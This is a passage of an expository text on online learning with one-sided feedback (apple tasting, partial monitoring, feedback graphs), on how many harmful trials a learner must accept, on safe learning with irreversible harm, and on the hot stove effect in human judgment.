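The rate remains √T even with a one-point penalty for every change of action, because the learner needs to change only twice in a run. In an ordinary bandit problem, the same penalty raises the rate to T^(2/3). A gambler must switch between two unknown machines to compare them, but a forager that eats a mushroom also learns what the loss from refusing it would have been.

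### Arrows between actions

Alon and colleagues describe feedback with a graph instead of a table of signals. Each action is a point, and an arrow from one action to another means that playing the first reveals the loss of the second. An arrow from an action to itself, called a *self-loop*, means that playing the action reveals its own loss.

An action is *strongly observable* if it has a self-loop or if every other action has an arrow to it. If every action is strongly observable, regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the graph. If every action has at least one incoming arrow but some are not strongly observable, the graph is *weakly observable* and regret grows like T^(2/3). If some action has no incoming arrow, regret is proportional to T.

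| Problem | Arrows | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | from every action to every action | strongly observable |
| Bandit | from each action to itself | strongly observable |
| Apple tasting | from acting to both actions | strongly observable |
| Label-efficient game | from asking to all three actions | weakly observable |

In apple tasting, refusing has no self-loop, because a forager that leaves a mushroom doesn't learn whether leaving it was an error. But refusing is still strongly observable, because acting, the only other action, has an arrow to it.

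Alon and colleagues illustrate how little a missing self-loop can matter with a police officer who chooses one of several places to stand each day. If criminals see the officer, they leave unnoticed, and in the evening the officer gets a report of every crime committed elsewhere. The officer never knows whether standing in a place prevented a crime there. Even so, the best achievable regret is the same as with full information, up to a constant factor, because the officer learns about crime in that place on any day spent elsewhere.

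Apple tasting would be harder with a second action that gives no feedback. Suppose a grower can taste an apple, sell it to a shop or sell it to a cider press, and only tasting reveals what either sale would have lost. Selling to the press then reveals nothing about the loss from selling to the shop. The feedback graph is weakly observable, and the regret rate rises to T^(2/3) if the losses can be arbitrary.

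That condition matters because the theory of feedback graphs lets the adversary choose the loss of every action separately. A fee of 0.2 makes the label-efficient game easy. This follows from the loss table, which fixes the fee and makes exactly one of the two guesses right, but not from the feedback graph, which is weakly observable whatever the fee.

A test may sometimes give no result. In *Learning on the Edge*, Esposito, van der Hoeven and colleagues (2022) studied graphs in which each arrow appears in a given round only with some probability, which the learner doesn't know beforehand, so feedback can be missing but is never false. If each arrow in apple tasting appears with probability ε, their regret bound grows like √(T/ε), up to logarithmic factors. If a taste reveals each loss only a quarter of the time, the bound roughly doubles.

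### Adding descriptions of the items

A real forager sees a mushroom's cap and gills before deciding whether to eat it. In partial monitoring, this kind of description is called a *context* or *side information*. Regret then measures how much worse the learner does than someone who knows how likely each item is to be good, given its description, and always takes the better action. This is a harder standard to meet than one fixed action, so the learner needs some assumption about how descriptions relate to labels.

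Grant and Leslie used *Thompson sampling*, which picks each action with the probability that it is best. They assumed a logistic model, in which each of *d* features has an unknown weight and the weighted sum of an item's features determines its probability of being good. In every round the learner draws one set of weights from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if those weights were true. The regret bound, √(*d*T log T) up to a constant, applies to regret averaged over the learner's initial beliefs, so it isn't guaranteed for each possible set of weights.

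Exact draws are impractical, so Grant and Leslie also devised an approximate version. They proved that its regret grows more slowly than T, assuming that every set of weights under consideration would lead the learner to act on at least some fixed share of the items. This assumption excludes rules like rule 8 in the shade example, which rejects every mushroom. A forager that came to believe such a rule would stop eating, so it would never discover its mistake.

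Grant and Leslie also examined *information-directed sampling*, which weighs the expected regret of a choice against the information it should provide. The standard version minimizes the squared expected regret divided by the expected information. In apple tasting, all the information comes from acting, so the amount of information doesn't affect the choice. The learner always acts unless its expected regret from acting is more than twice that from refusing. A forager with an expected regret of 0.1 from refusing and 0.2 from eating would therefore eat, even if it would learn almost nothing from the label. They preferred a version that accounts for the amount of information.

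However, information-directed sampling works well in more games than Thompson sampling does. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023) proved in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* that information-directed sampling achieves nearly the best rate in every game with finitely many actions, if losses and signals depend linearly on the unknown quantities. Thompson sampling fails in the label-efficient game with a fee of 1. It never sees a label there because it takes only actions that are best under some set of weights, and asking for a label is never best.

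In *Randomized Confidence Bounds for Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2024), Heuillet, Ahmad and Durand describe a learner that estimates the loss difference between neighbouring actions, with a margin of error, and keeps exploring until the estimate exceeds the margin. Randomizing the margin never widens it, so the learner can stop exploring sooner. If the probability of each outcome depends linearly on *d* features, regret grows no faster than *d*√T log T in easy games and √*d* T^(2/3) (log T)^(1/3) in hard ones.

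They ran 96 simulated games of 20,000 rounds each, with ten features. Their method ended with the lowest regret in both apple tasting and the label-efficient game. Grant and Leslie's information-directed method did better in apple tasting over the first 7,500 rounds, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of items, which makes long runs impractical.

Heuillet and colleagues also applied partial monitoring to checking the output of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. The learner must find out whether the error rate for each predicted class exceeds a tolerance τ. A check incurs a loss of 1 and reveals whether the prediction was right. Skipping the check reveals nothing and incurs a loss of 1/τ if the prediction was wrong. Checking therefore has the lower expected loss exactly when the error rate is above τ. In simulations with evenly distributed classes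 and errors, the learner needed 15% fewer checks than a fixed schedule at a tolerance of 2.5%, and 73% fewer at 20%, while identifying the classes with too many errors about as accurately.

Linear and logistic models are too simple for many kinds of description. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) allows any class of models that a regression method can fit, including nonlinear ones. It assumes that the class contains the true model and that outcomes are random given the description, though an adversary may choose the descriptions. For a finite class of *N* models, regret grows at most like √(T log *N*) in easy games and (T² log *N*)^(1/3) in hard ones, with constants that depend on the tables.

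For apple tasting, their learner estimates the loss of both actions and takes the one that looks worse with probability 1/(2 + κ*g*), where *g* is the estimated gap between them and κ is a tuning parameter. If κ is 100, the forager eats about 2% of the time when eating looks worse by 0.5, and 25% of the time when it looks worse by only 0.02. The forager therefore experiments most when the two choices look nearly equal, and in both cases the estimated extra loss is below 1/κ, or 0.01 per round.

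Their main experiment involved two language models, a cheap weak one and an expensive strong one. The learner could serve the weak model's answer, which revealed nothing, or query the strong model, whose answer the researchers treated as correct. Each query incurred a loss of 1, and serving a wrong answer from the weak model incurred a loss of between 1.8 and 3.3. As in the orchard, the informative action was therefore the cautious one. On 12,648 questions, described by 138 features, the method had a lower average loss than an older method based on confidence bounds. The nonlinear version also beat Grant and Leslie's Thompson sampling. The researchers chose each method's settings after seeing which worked best, so a live system would probably do somewhat worse. A simple method that explores first and then commits was also competitive, despite its T^(2/3) rate.

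### What "easy" leaves out

Grant and Leslie warn that "easy" refers to how well a learner can do, and that the best learner may still be hard to design. The class depends only on regret, so it indicates little about harm. If 50.1% of a million mushrooms are good, a forager with zero regret may have eaten 499,000 bad ones.

An "easy" game can still have a large regret over a given number of rounds, because the classification ignores constants. For example, an easy game with a regret of 100√T does worse than a hard one with a regret of T^(2/3) until T reaches a trillion.

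The theory also fixes the losses before T grows, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a poisoning is as bad as 50 missed meals. Apple tasting is still locally observable, and therefore still easy, because the forager can count each "bad" signal as −50 instead of −1. But to use a bound meant for losses between 0 and 1, the forager must divide every loss by 50 and then multiply the resulting bound by 50. This makes the guarantee, measured in missed meals, 50 times weaker.

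A fatal mushroom doesn't fit the tables, because they assume that every round takes place. One could count death as the loss of all remaining meals, but that can be as many as T, and rescaling then turns a guarantee of √T into one of T√T. For a forager with 10,000 meals ahead of it, this guarantee is useless, because it only limits the loss to about a million meals.

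## How many harmful trials a learner must accept

If only one of endlessly many species is good, a forager that uses the random-trial conversion for a million rounds may eat about 1,000 bad mushrooms and pass up about 1,000 good ones. The two numbers match because the conversion weights both errors equally. A forager that fears poison more than hunger will want to eat fewer bad mushrooms, so it needs to know how many more good ones it must pass up. A bound on total errors doesn't show this tradeoff, but a slightly modified block argument does.

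### A cap on harmful trials

Suppose the forager wants to make at most *k* harmful trials on average, whatever the sequence, where *k* is at least 1. The adversary prepares 2*k* species and shows each one for T/(2*k*) rounds in a row. The trade then follows in three steps:

1. If all the species are bad, the forager makes at least one harmful trial in every block where it eats anything. Its chances of eating in each block therefore add up to at most *k*.
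2. There are 2*k* blocks, so in at least one of them the chance is at most ½.
3. The adversary makes that block's species the good one. Until the forager eats it, everything looks the same as if it were bad. So with probability at least ½, the forager refuses it all T/(2*k*) times.

The forager therefore misses at least T/(4*k*) good mushrooms on average. Using 2*k* species gives the largest lower bound from this argument. With 4*k* species, for example, the bound is only 3T/(16*k*).

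A simple method comes close to this limit. In each round where the surviving rules disagree, the forager eats with probability *k*/T. There are at most T such rounds, so it makes at most *k* harmful trials on average, and it refuses the good species fewer than T/*k* times on average before trying it. That is within a factor of four of the lower bound. For a million rounds, the limits are:

| Cap on expected harmful trials | Good items any learner can be made to miss | Good items missed with random trials, at most |
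|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 |

Halving the harmful trials doubles the missed meals, and for any cap on harmful trials, a longer game means more missed meals. A forager can't guarantee keeping both expected numbers to 100 for more than 40,000 rounds.

The lower bound still holds when the learner chooses the order, as in the game that Devale and colleagues studied. Random order doesn't help much either. Long and colleagues devised a simpler conversion for items drawn at random, but if 2*k* species are equally common, a forager that can risk testing only half of them will still miss the good one about half the time.

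### Caps that hold in every run

An unlucky run can exceed a cap on the average number of harmful trials. If every mushroom belongs to a new bad species and the cap is 10, about one forager in twenty will eat more than 15 mushrooms.

A deterministic learner can stay within its cap on harmful trials in every run. For classes of Littlestone dimension 1, Raman and colleagues describe a learner that gives each rule up to *r* missed chances before following it. They prove that it makes at most 1 + T/*r* harmful trials and misses at most *r* good items. They set *r* to √T to keep the total low, but a cautious forager can choose a larger *r*.

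For the class with one good species, the best possible tradeoff has an exact formula. To eat at most *k* bad mushrooms, the forager refuses each species the first T/(*k* + 1) times, rounded down, and eats it the next time. With *k* = 10 and a million rounds, an eleventh trial is impossible, and the forager misses at most 90,909 good mushrooms. No deterministic learner with the same cap can guarantee fewer misses. The adversary can show 11 species 90,909 times each. If every species the forager tries is bad, the cap forces it to leave at least one untried, and the adversary can make that one good.

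Learners for larger classes have a similar parameter. For *n* rules, Chase and Mehalel's learner makes at most η*T* + 1 harmful trials over *T* rounds and misses about (log₂ *n*)/η good items, where η sets how fast a rule gains weight. With a million rules and a million rounds, setting η to 0.0005 limits harmful trials to 501 and missed good items to about 39,900.

When the learner chooses the order of *n* items, Devale and colleagues instead set a threshold *s* and have the learner discard every rule that accepts at most *s* of the remaining items. This limits the missed good items to *s* and, for a class of VC dimension *d*, the harmful trials to 1 + (*dn* ln *n*)/*s*. They choose *s* to make the two limits nearly equal, but the proof works for other thresholds.

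### When one harmful trial outweighs many missed meals

The forager may decide how many missed meals, *c*, it would accept to avoid one poisoning, instead of fixing a cap. In the class with one good species, the total loss from random trials with a cap of *k* is then equivalent to at most *ck* + T/*k* missed meals. This bound is smallest when *k* = √(T/*c*), where it equals 2√(*c*T).

The block argument gives a matching lower bound. Suppose the adversary prepares *m* species and divides the rounds equally among them. If the forager has at least an even chance of eating each one when all are bad, its expected cost is at least *cm*/2. Otherwise the adversary can make it miss at least T/(2*m*) good mushrooms on average. With *m* = √(T/*c*), both amounts equal ½√(*c*T). For a million rounds:

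| Weight *c* of one harmful trial | Best cap *k* | Cost with random trials, at most | Cost any learner can be made to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 100 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 2,000,000 | 500,000 |

If each poisoning becomes 100 times worse, the forager should cut its harmful trials only by a factor of ten, so the total harm from those trials still rises tenfold.

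In the last row, random trials have a worse guarantee than never eating, which loses at most a million meals. The two guarantees are equal when *c* is T/4, or 250,000 here. At that weight, the forager can still do better by capping harmful trials at one. If it refuses each species the first T/2 times and then eats it, its loss is at most *c* + T/2, or 750,000 missed meals. The possible gain over never eating shrinks as *c* grows. Suppose the adversary shows a single species for the whole game, and the forager would try it with probability *q* if it were bad. The expected loss is at least *cq* if the species is bad and at least (1 − *q*)T if it is good. When *c* is ten times T, no *q* keeps both bounds below 10T/11, or about 0.91T, so the guarantee for never eating is at most 10% worse than the best possible. To match that guarantee, the forager must also keep its expected harmful trials to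 at most T/*c*, or a tenth of a trial in a lifetime, so it can hardly learn at all.

### Classes that a fixed number of trials can settle

In a finite class, after enough harmful trials, the forager no longer has to trade one error for the other. With the eight shade rules, a forager that eats whenever a surviving rule allows it makes at most seven harmful trials, for a loss of at most 7*c* over any horizon. If *c* is 100, that limit is equivalent to 700 missed meals, while the loss for the class with one good species is at least 5,000 over a million rounds.

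A forager that stops one trial short can miss many good mushrooms. Suppose a deterministic forager accepts at most six harmful trials, and the adversary shows shades 1 to 7 in order, each for a seventh of the game. If all seven are bad, the forager leaves at least one shade untried. The adversary can then make that shade and all the darker ones good, so in a million rounds the forager misses at least 142,857 good mushrooms. If it had been willing to make a seventh trial, it would have missed none.

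A larger finite class can behave like an infinite one for a long time. If exactly one of 1,000 species is good, 999 harmful trials are always enough to find it. But an adversary using only 20 species can make a forager who accepts at most 10 harmful trials miss 25,000 good mushrooms in a million rounds. Accepting up to 999 harmful trials gives a better guarantee than random trials only when T is above about 250,000*c*, which is 250,000 rounds if the two errors count equally and 25 million if a poisoning is as bad as 100 missed meals.

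### The two limits with full information

Littlestone and Long (1993), in *On-Line Learning with Linear Loss Constraints*, studied a learner that sees every label and must keep its numbers of harmful trials and missed good items, M₊ and M₋, within a given constraint. They describe an optimal general-purpose algorithm and apply it to linear inequalities, such as a limit on *c*M₊ + M₋. A journal version co-written with Helmbold followed the apple-tasting paper in the same issue in 2000 (dblp, *Nick Littlestone*). Raman and colleagues note that the algorithm in that version has to check whether a learner with certain properties exists. Their own algorithm needs only the depths D(*w*) of the trees that the class shatters.

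A linear limit gives the learner more freedom than two separate caps. Suppose the forager has the eight shade rules and a mycologist, and a harmful trial costs three points while a missed good item costs one. It can keep its total to four points, because the points it has left determine how many rules it can still handle:

| Points left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules it can handle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

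With eight rules and four points, the forager refuses a mushroom if at most five rules accept it. If that is a mistake, only those five or fewer rules survive, and the forager has three points left, which is enough for them. If six or more rules accept the mushroom, the forager eats it. If that is a mistake, at most two rules survive, and the one remaining point is enough for them.

The forager ends up either missing up to four good mushrooms without being poisoned, or being poisoned once and missing at most one. It couldn't have guaranteed either outcome in advance. A forager limited to four missed mushrooms and no poisonings can handle only five shade rules, and the same is true of a forager limited to one missed mushroom and one poisoning.

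With full information, the forager's only error on the class with one good species is one missed meal, however bad a poisoning would be. Without the mycologist, the total loss is at least ½√(*c*T), so the forager must trade poisonings against missed meals only because labels are missing.

Long and colleagues' conversion connects the two settings because it needs separate limits for its inner learner. If a harmful trial has weight *c*, the best trial probability falls from √(M₋/T) to √(M₋/(*c*T)), and the bound on the weighted total of mistakes becomes *c*M₊ + 2√(*c*T·M₋).

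A cap on harmful trials also affects which inner learner is best. In the earlier example with a million shades and 10,000 rounds, width 4 gave the lowest bound on total errors, with up to 243 harmful trials and up to 170 missed good mushrooms. If the forager accepts at most 100 harmful trials, the width-4 inner learner may use up to 70 of them, which leaves 30 for random trials, and the forager may miss up to 997 good mushrooms. The width-5 learner uses at most 42, which leaves 58 for random trials and lowers the limit on missed good mushrooms to 686, even though the inner learner itself may miss one more.

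### When a harmful trial can end the game

All these limits assume that the forager survives its harmful trials. Suppose each harmful trial has an independent 5% chance of killing it. Over 10,000 rounds with one good species, the conversion allows about 100 harmful trials on average. The forager's chance of surviving 100 such trials is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

The deterministic forager with a fixed cap shows how survival trades against missed meals. For a million rounds:

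| Cap on harmful trials | Good items missed, at worst | Chance of surviving that many harmful trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 95% |
| 2 | 333,333 | 90% |
| 10 | 90,909 | 60% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 1,996 | about 7 in a trillion |

This problem is easy to miss because the usual definition of learning requires only that the error rate fall towards zero. A learner meets that requirement if its number of harmful trials grows like √T, but survival depends on their total, so its chance of surviving also falls towards zero.

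Counting harmful trials can make a reckless forager look careful. If every mushroom is bad, a forager that eats each one it finds makes only 20 harmful trials on average before it dies. A forager that survives the whole game may make more.

One remedy is to treat death as missing every good mushroom the forager would have found afterward. A harmful trial with a 5% risk of death then causes at most 0.05T missed meals on average, so *c* is at most T/20. The formula for the best cap gives *k* = √20, or about 4.5 harmful trials, regardless of the number of rounds. At the 10% to 20% death rates that Brandecker and colleagues report for amatoxins, the formula gives two or three harmful trials. Once the risk reaches 25%, random trials have no better guarantee than never eating.

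Even with the best cap, the expected loss at a 5% risk may be as much as 45% of the rounds. For this class, the loss grows as √T when death is impossible, but when death is possible no learner can make it grow more slowly than T. If a learner's harmful trials stay below a fixed number as the game gets longer, then by the block argument it misses a fixed share of the rounds. If they keep increasing, it almost certainly dies, and an adversary can save most of the good mushrooms until after its death.

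Classes of effective width 1 avoid this because the number of harmful trials has a limit that doesn't depend on T. With the eight shade rules, the forager has at least a 70% chance of surviving, however long the game lasts. If only one species is bad, the chance is at least 95%.

The mistake bound still applies to a village that shares its records. If 1,000 villagers take turns eating, 100 harmful trials kill about five of them on average.

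## Why a learner that acts only when certain never learns

A forager that eats a mushroom only when it is certain the mushroom is good will never eat a bad one, but it will also never learn anything, however many mushrooms it sees.

### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. One of the rules that the learner considers possible labels every item correctly.
2. The learner's only feedback is the label, good or bad, which it sees after acting.
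3. The learner acts only when every surviving rule calls the item good.

The learner acts only when every surviving rule predicts that the item is good. The true rule is among them, so the label is always "good" and the learner deletes no rules. When it refuses, it sees no label and again deletes nothing. The version space therefore never changes, and neither does the set of items the learner is willing to act on.

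With the eight shade rules, rule 8 keeps this forager from ever eating. Suppose it knows that rule 8 is false. The other seven rules all accept shade 7, so it eats the darkest mushrooms, and they all turn out to be good. It learns nothing about shade 6 from eating them, so it can't rule out rule 7, which rejects that shade. If rule 1 is true, every mushroom is good, but the forager never eats six of the seven shades.

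Letting the learner choose the order of the items doesn't help. Devale and colleagues also let the learner treat identical items differently, so it can test one copy before deciding about the rest, but a learner that acts only when certain won't test the first copy.

### One mushroom and two rules

In the smallest case, the same kind of mushroom appears in every round, and there are only two possible rules, that it is good or that it is bad. The cautious forager refuses it in all T rounds, although a single bite would show which rule is correct.

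Accepting a small risk hardly helps. Suppose the forager's expected number of harmful trials must be at most δ, where δ is less than 1. If the mushroom is bad, the probability that the forager ever eats one is at most δ. If the mushroom is good, the forager observes the same things as in the bad case until it first eats, so it still misses all T mushrooms with probability at least 1 − δ, and misses at least (1 − δ)T on average.

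With δ = 1% and 10,000 rounds, the forager misses at least 9,900 good mushrooms on average. It can achieve this minimum by eating the first mushroom with probability δ, continuing to eat if that one is good, and otherwise never eating. The minimum is zero when δ is 1 because one harmful trial is enough here, though larger classes may need many more.

### When the harmless action reveals the label

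The same caution works well in the orchard, where tasting is harmless. A worker who sells an apple only when every surviving rule classifies it as sound never sells a rotten one, and still learns by tasting the doubtful apples.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a general model of this kind, in which the learner must either predict correctly or answer "I don't know", and sees the label whenever it gives that answer. Without noise, a learner that predicts only when all the surviving rules agree makes no errors and, like the forager that pays a mycologist, needs fewer labels than there are rules. Li and colleagues note that in apple tasting the learner can't get a label without predicting "good".

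In one of their examples, a bar has ten regulars. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second regular, the peacemaker, is there too. There are 90 possible pairs of fighter and peacemaker, so an owner who only has to predict fights needs to answer "I don't know" on at most 89 evenings.

Now suppose the owner admits only groups that are certain to be peaceful. The owner then admits either all ten regulars or nobody, because any other group might contain the troublemaker and lack the peacemaker. Every evening is peaceful, and the owner never finds out who the troublemaker is.

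Even when refusals reveal labels, certainty can take a long time. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, consider a class in which exactly one of 2ⁿ items is good. For *n* = 20, a learner allowed no mistakes can have to answer "I don't know" 1,048,575 times. A learner allowed one mistake never has to, because it can call every item bad until it is wrong.

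### Does noise help?

Suppose one label in ten is wrong at random. A forager that eats a mushroom only when every rule calls it good will now sometimes see the label "bad". But all the rules predict that label equally often for these mushrooms, so seeing it doesn't favour any rule. The labels would be informative only if the rules agreed that a mushroom was worth eating but disagreed about how likely it was to be good.

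Noise can also trap a learner that is much less cautious. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) studies a learner that always takes the action that looks best so far and never explores. The paper defines a *decoy* as a false model under which an inferior action is best, but which correctly predicts how well that action does. Trying the action therefore never reveals that the model is false. If a finite class of models contains a decoy, the learner has a positive probability of getting stuck on the decoy's action forever. If the class contains no decoy, regret grows only logarithmically with T.

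In apple tasting, when acting is the better choice, any model that wrongly favours refusing is a decoy. Refusing leads to the same observation under the decoy as under the true model, so the learner can't tell from refusing which one is right.

For example, suppose each mushroom of some kind is good with probability 60%, independently of the others. A forager eats them until it has eaten more bad ones than good ones, and then stops. If the game never ends, two thirds of such foragers eventually stop and never start again, though eating is the better choice. Even if 90% of the mushrooms are good, one forager in nine stops. A forager that makes the opposite mistake and eats too many bad mushrooms corrects it, because it sees their labels.

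Noise also raises the number of labels a learner needs. By Li and colleagues' formula, a learner needs about 1,060 labels to estimate the share of good mushrooms to within five percentage points with 99% confidence. In apple tasting, the forager would have to eat a mushroom to get each label.

### Acting at 99% confidence

A Bayesian learner gives each rule a probability and updates those probabilities after every label. It could act whenever an item is at least 99% likely to be good, instead of waiting for certainty.

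Even then, in the case with one mushroom and two rules, whether the forager ever learns depends only on its starting probability. A forager that starts 98% sure that the mushroom is good refuses it, so it sees no label and stays 98% sure forever. A forager that starts 99.5% sure eats the mushroom in the first round and learns whether it is good.

Considering more hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an extreme example using AIXI, a theoretical Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment. In the example, the agent's starting probabilities make it think that departing from some fixed policy probably leads to "hell", where it never gets any reward again. While the agent follows the policy, it sees the same things whether or not hell exists, so its belief in hell stays constant. In one version this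 belief is about 99%, and the agent never departs from the policy as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from following it.

A 99% threshold can work when labels for some items raise the probability that others are good. Suppose a forager works from dark caps towards pale ones on a scale of 100 shades. At each step, it thinks there is a 1% chance that the next shade is the first bad one, and it keeps learning only because it accepts that risk and eats. If its probabilities are accurate, it has a 63% chance of reaching a bad mushroom somewhere on the scale.

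Small risks add up in the same way when the acts are independent:

| Risk per act | Chance of harm in 25 acts | Acts until harm is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 7 |
| 1% | 22% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 693 |

To keep its total risk of poisoning to 1% over 10,000 mushrooms, a forager must be about 99.9999% sure that each one it eats is safe. As the number of mushrooms grows, this threshold approaches certainty, and the forager can test fewer doubtful ones.

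The 93% figure comes from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which tested this kind of caution in simulation. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a certain level set off an explosion that ended the run. A *guardrail* blocked any action that was too dangerous under at least one sufficiently plausible theory. When even improbable theories counted, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely set off an explosion but earned little. When only the most probable theories counted, the agent often set one off.

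The guarantee from Bengio and colleagues shows why a safe setting is so restrictive. The guardrail started with 1,024 equally likely theories. To have a 99% guarantee of keeping the true theory among those it considers throughout, it must include even theories with about a hundred-thousandth of the combined probability of the more likely ones. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

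### Better feedback and wrong rules

Graded feedback can teach a learner something even when it is certain that an act is safe. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, compare safe-or-unsafe labels with numerical safety scores on a scale where safety changes at a single point. With labels, the learner is unsure about everything between the safe and unsafe examples it has seen. If it gets scores that follow a straight line, it can predict roughly where the line crosses from safe to unsafe, even if the scores are noisy. A forager that could measure traces of toxin in the mushrooms it already eats might predict which paler ones are dangerous.

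A learner can also get labels by asking a person. Bennett and colleagues designed a learner that acts only when every surviving rule classifies the action as safe, yet still learns. It uses safe actions to reach situations where the rules disagree, and asks a person for the labels afterwards. In their example, a cleaning robot can always choose not to move, and its owner can tell it later whether driving over a cable would have been safe.

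The guarantee still requires the true rule to be in the class. If it isn't, a learner can be certain and wrong. Suppose a forager has dismissed rule 8 and, considering only the other seven, is certain that shade 7 is good. It eats a mushroom of that shade. If the mushroom is bad, the label contradicts all seven rules at once. The forager has learned something by acting, but it had to eat a bad mushroom and has no rule left to follow. If all seven rules had instead wrongly classified a good mushroom as bad, the forager would not have eaten it and would never have discovered the error.

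### Heaven or Hell

In the case with one mushroom, the forager can refuse safely, and it learns from one bite what to do for the rest of the game. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes a problem called Heaven or Hell, which has neither advantage. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

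Suppose heaven gives one point per round and hell gives none. If the agent chooses the left action with probability *p*, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)T when heaven is on the left and *p*T when heaven is on the right. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so no agent can guarantee an expected loss below half the maximum.

In this problem, a wrong first action is also irreversible. The first action reveals the answer, but an agent in hell can't use it, so accepting one harmful trial, which helped with the mushroom, doesn't help here. When damage isn't permanent, a learner that takes more risks can do much better. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) shows that a learner that accepts some damage can identify every unsafe action in a finite expected time.

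Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, proved a similar result for an agent that can refuse safely but faces harm of unlimited size. Refusing always gives zero reward, and acting gives at most one point per round. The agent knows that similar situations have similar rewards, but every situation it meets is at distance T from the one situation where acting is known to be good. There are two possibilities:

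- Acting always gives one point, so an agent that never acts loses T points.
- The reward from acting falls by L points for each unit of distance, so a single act loses LT − 1 points.

The agent can't tell the two cases apart until it acts. If both are equally likely, its expected loss is at least half the smaller of T and LT − 1. With L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, that is about 5,000 points. A graded signal doesn't help, because the agent has no safe situation close enough to learn from.

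A learner can avoid this problem only under a further assumption. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* sorts earlier work by whether it assumes that agents can recover from every error, that they know enough in advance to avoid disaster, or that they can get help. Some of the work that assumes recovery judges an agent only by how well it does from its current position. By that standard, an agent trapped in a disaster is successful, since all its remaining actions are equally bad. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) instead gives the agent a mentor, because an agent relying on trial and error alone can't know whether an untried action will lead to an excellent outcome or a disaster.

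### When refusing forever is right

The certainty argument shows that a learner this cautious never learns, but not that it ought to take more risks. Suppose a forager thinks that the one kind of mushroom is good with probability *p*, and considers a poisoning as bad as *c* missed meals. Testing the mushroom in the first round has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*c*, and never eating has an expected loss of *p*T. The forager should therefore test it when

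*p* > *c* / (*c* + T).

If *c* is 50 and T is 10,000, the threshold is about 0.5%. The same forager would need to be 98% sure if it considered only the next meal and not what it could learn from eating. The threshold reaches 99% only if a poisoning is 99 times as bad as missing every meal in the game. In that case, a forager that is 90% sure the mushroom is good should never eat it.

Caring less about the future also raises the threshold. If each meal counts for 1% less than the one before, all future meals are worth only 100 meals today, and the threshold rises from 0.5% to 33%. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) reports the same effect in problems with two slot machines. A gambler who discounts future rewards can stop learning before finding the better machine, even when playing optimally. Without discounting, a gambler who follows a standard optimal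 rule keeps learning until they find the better machine.

For their own learner, Liaw and Plaut assume that acting is beneficial in at least one known situation. Without that assumption, they write, the best policy would be to refuse every time.

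## What people, spam filters and lenders do when refusals teach nothing

A learner can end up avoiding good things even if it doesn't demand certainty before acting. It corrects overly optimistic beliefs by acting on them, but it never tests overly pessimistic ones, because they lead it not to act. These uncorrected errors accumulate and make the learner too pessimistic, like the foragers that gave up on mostly good mushrooms.

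Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March proposed that ordinary learning from experience can make people and organizations act as if they dislike risk and change. This behaviour is common, and the usual explanation is their character.

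### Two equally good restaurants

Suppose a diner lives near two restaurants, A and B, and each serves a good meal half of the time. The diner tries each one once, then always goes to the one with the higher share of good meals so far. Here is a run in which B has an unlucky start:

| Evening | Restaurant | Meal | A's share of good meals | B's share of good meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | good | 100% | – |
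| 2 | B | bad | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | A | bad | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | A | good | 67% | 0% |
| 5 | A | bad | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | A | good | 60% | 0% |

The diner's first estimate of A was too high, and later meals bring it down towards the true 50%. The first estimate of B was too low, but the diner never goes back, because one good meal keeps A's share of good meals above B's zero. Half of all diners would have one good and one bad meal on their first two evenings, so half would give up on one of two identical restaurants after a single visit.

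Most people give a restaurant more than one chance, but this doesn't always remove the bias. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024), Denrell shows that the bias remains even if a bad impression only makes the learner take a smaller sample. Suppose many diners each eat twice at a new restaurant that is good half of the time. Those who have at least one good meal go back twice more. The average estimate then depends on what the others do:

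| Return visits after two bad meals | Average estimate among all diners |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 50% |

The average is right only if the disappointed diners return as often as everyone else.

Online reviews can have the same problem. Denrell points out that if customers review only what they buy and avoid products with poor reviews, bad reviews last longer than good ones and make average ratings too low.

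### Good beans that nobody eats

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested the effect with a computer game called BeanFest. Players saw beans that differed in shape and number of speckles, and decided whether to eat each one. A good bean added 10 units of energy and a bad one removed 10. Players learned nothing about a bean when they refused it. They saw each of 36 beans three times and earned money for the energy they had left. No simple rule separated the good beans from the bad, so players had to learn about several kinds.

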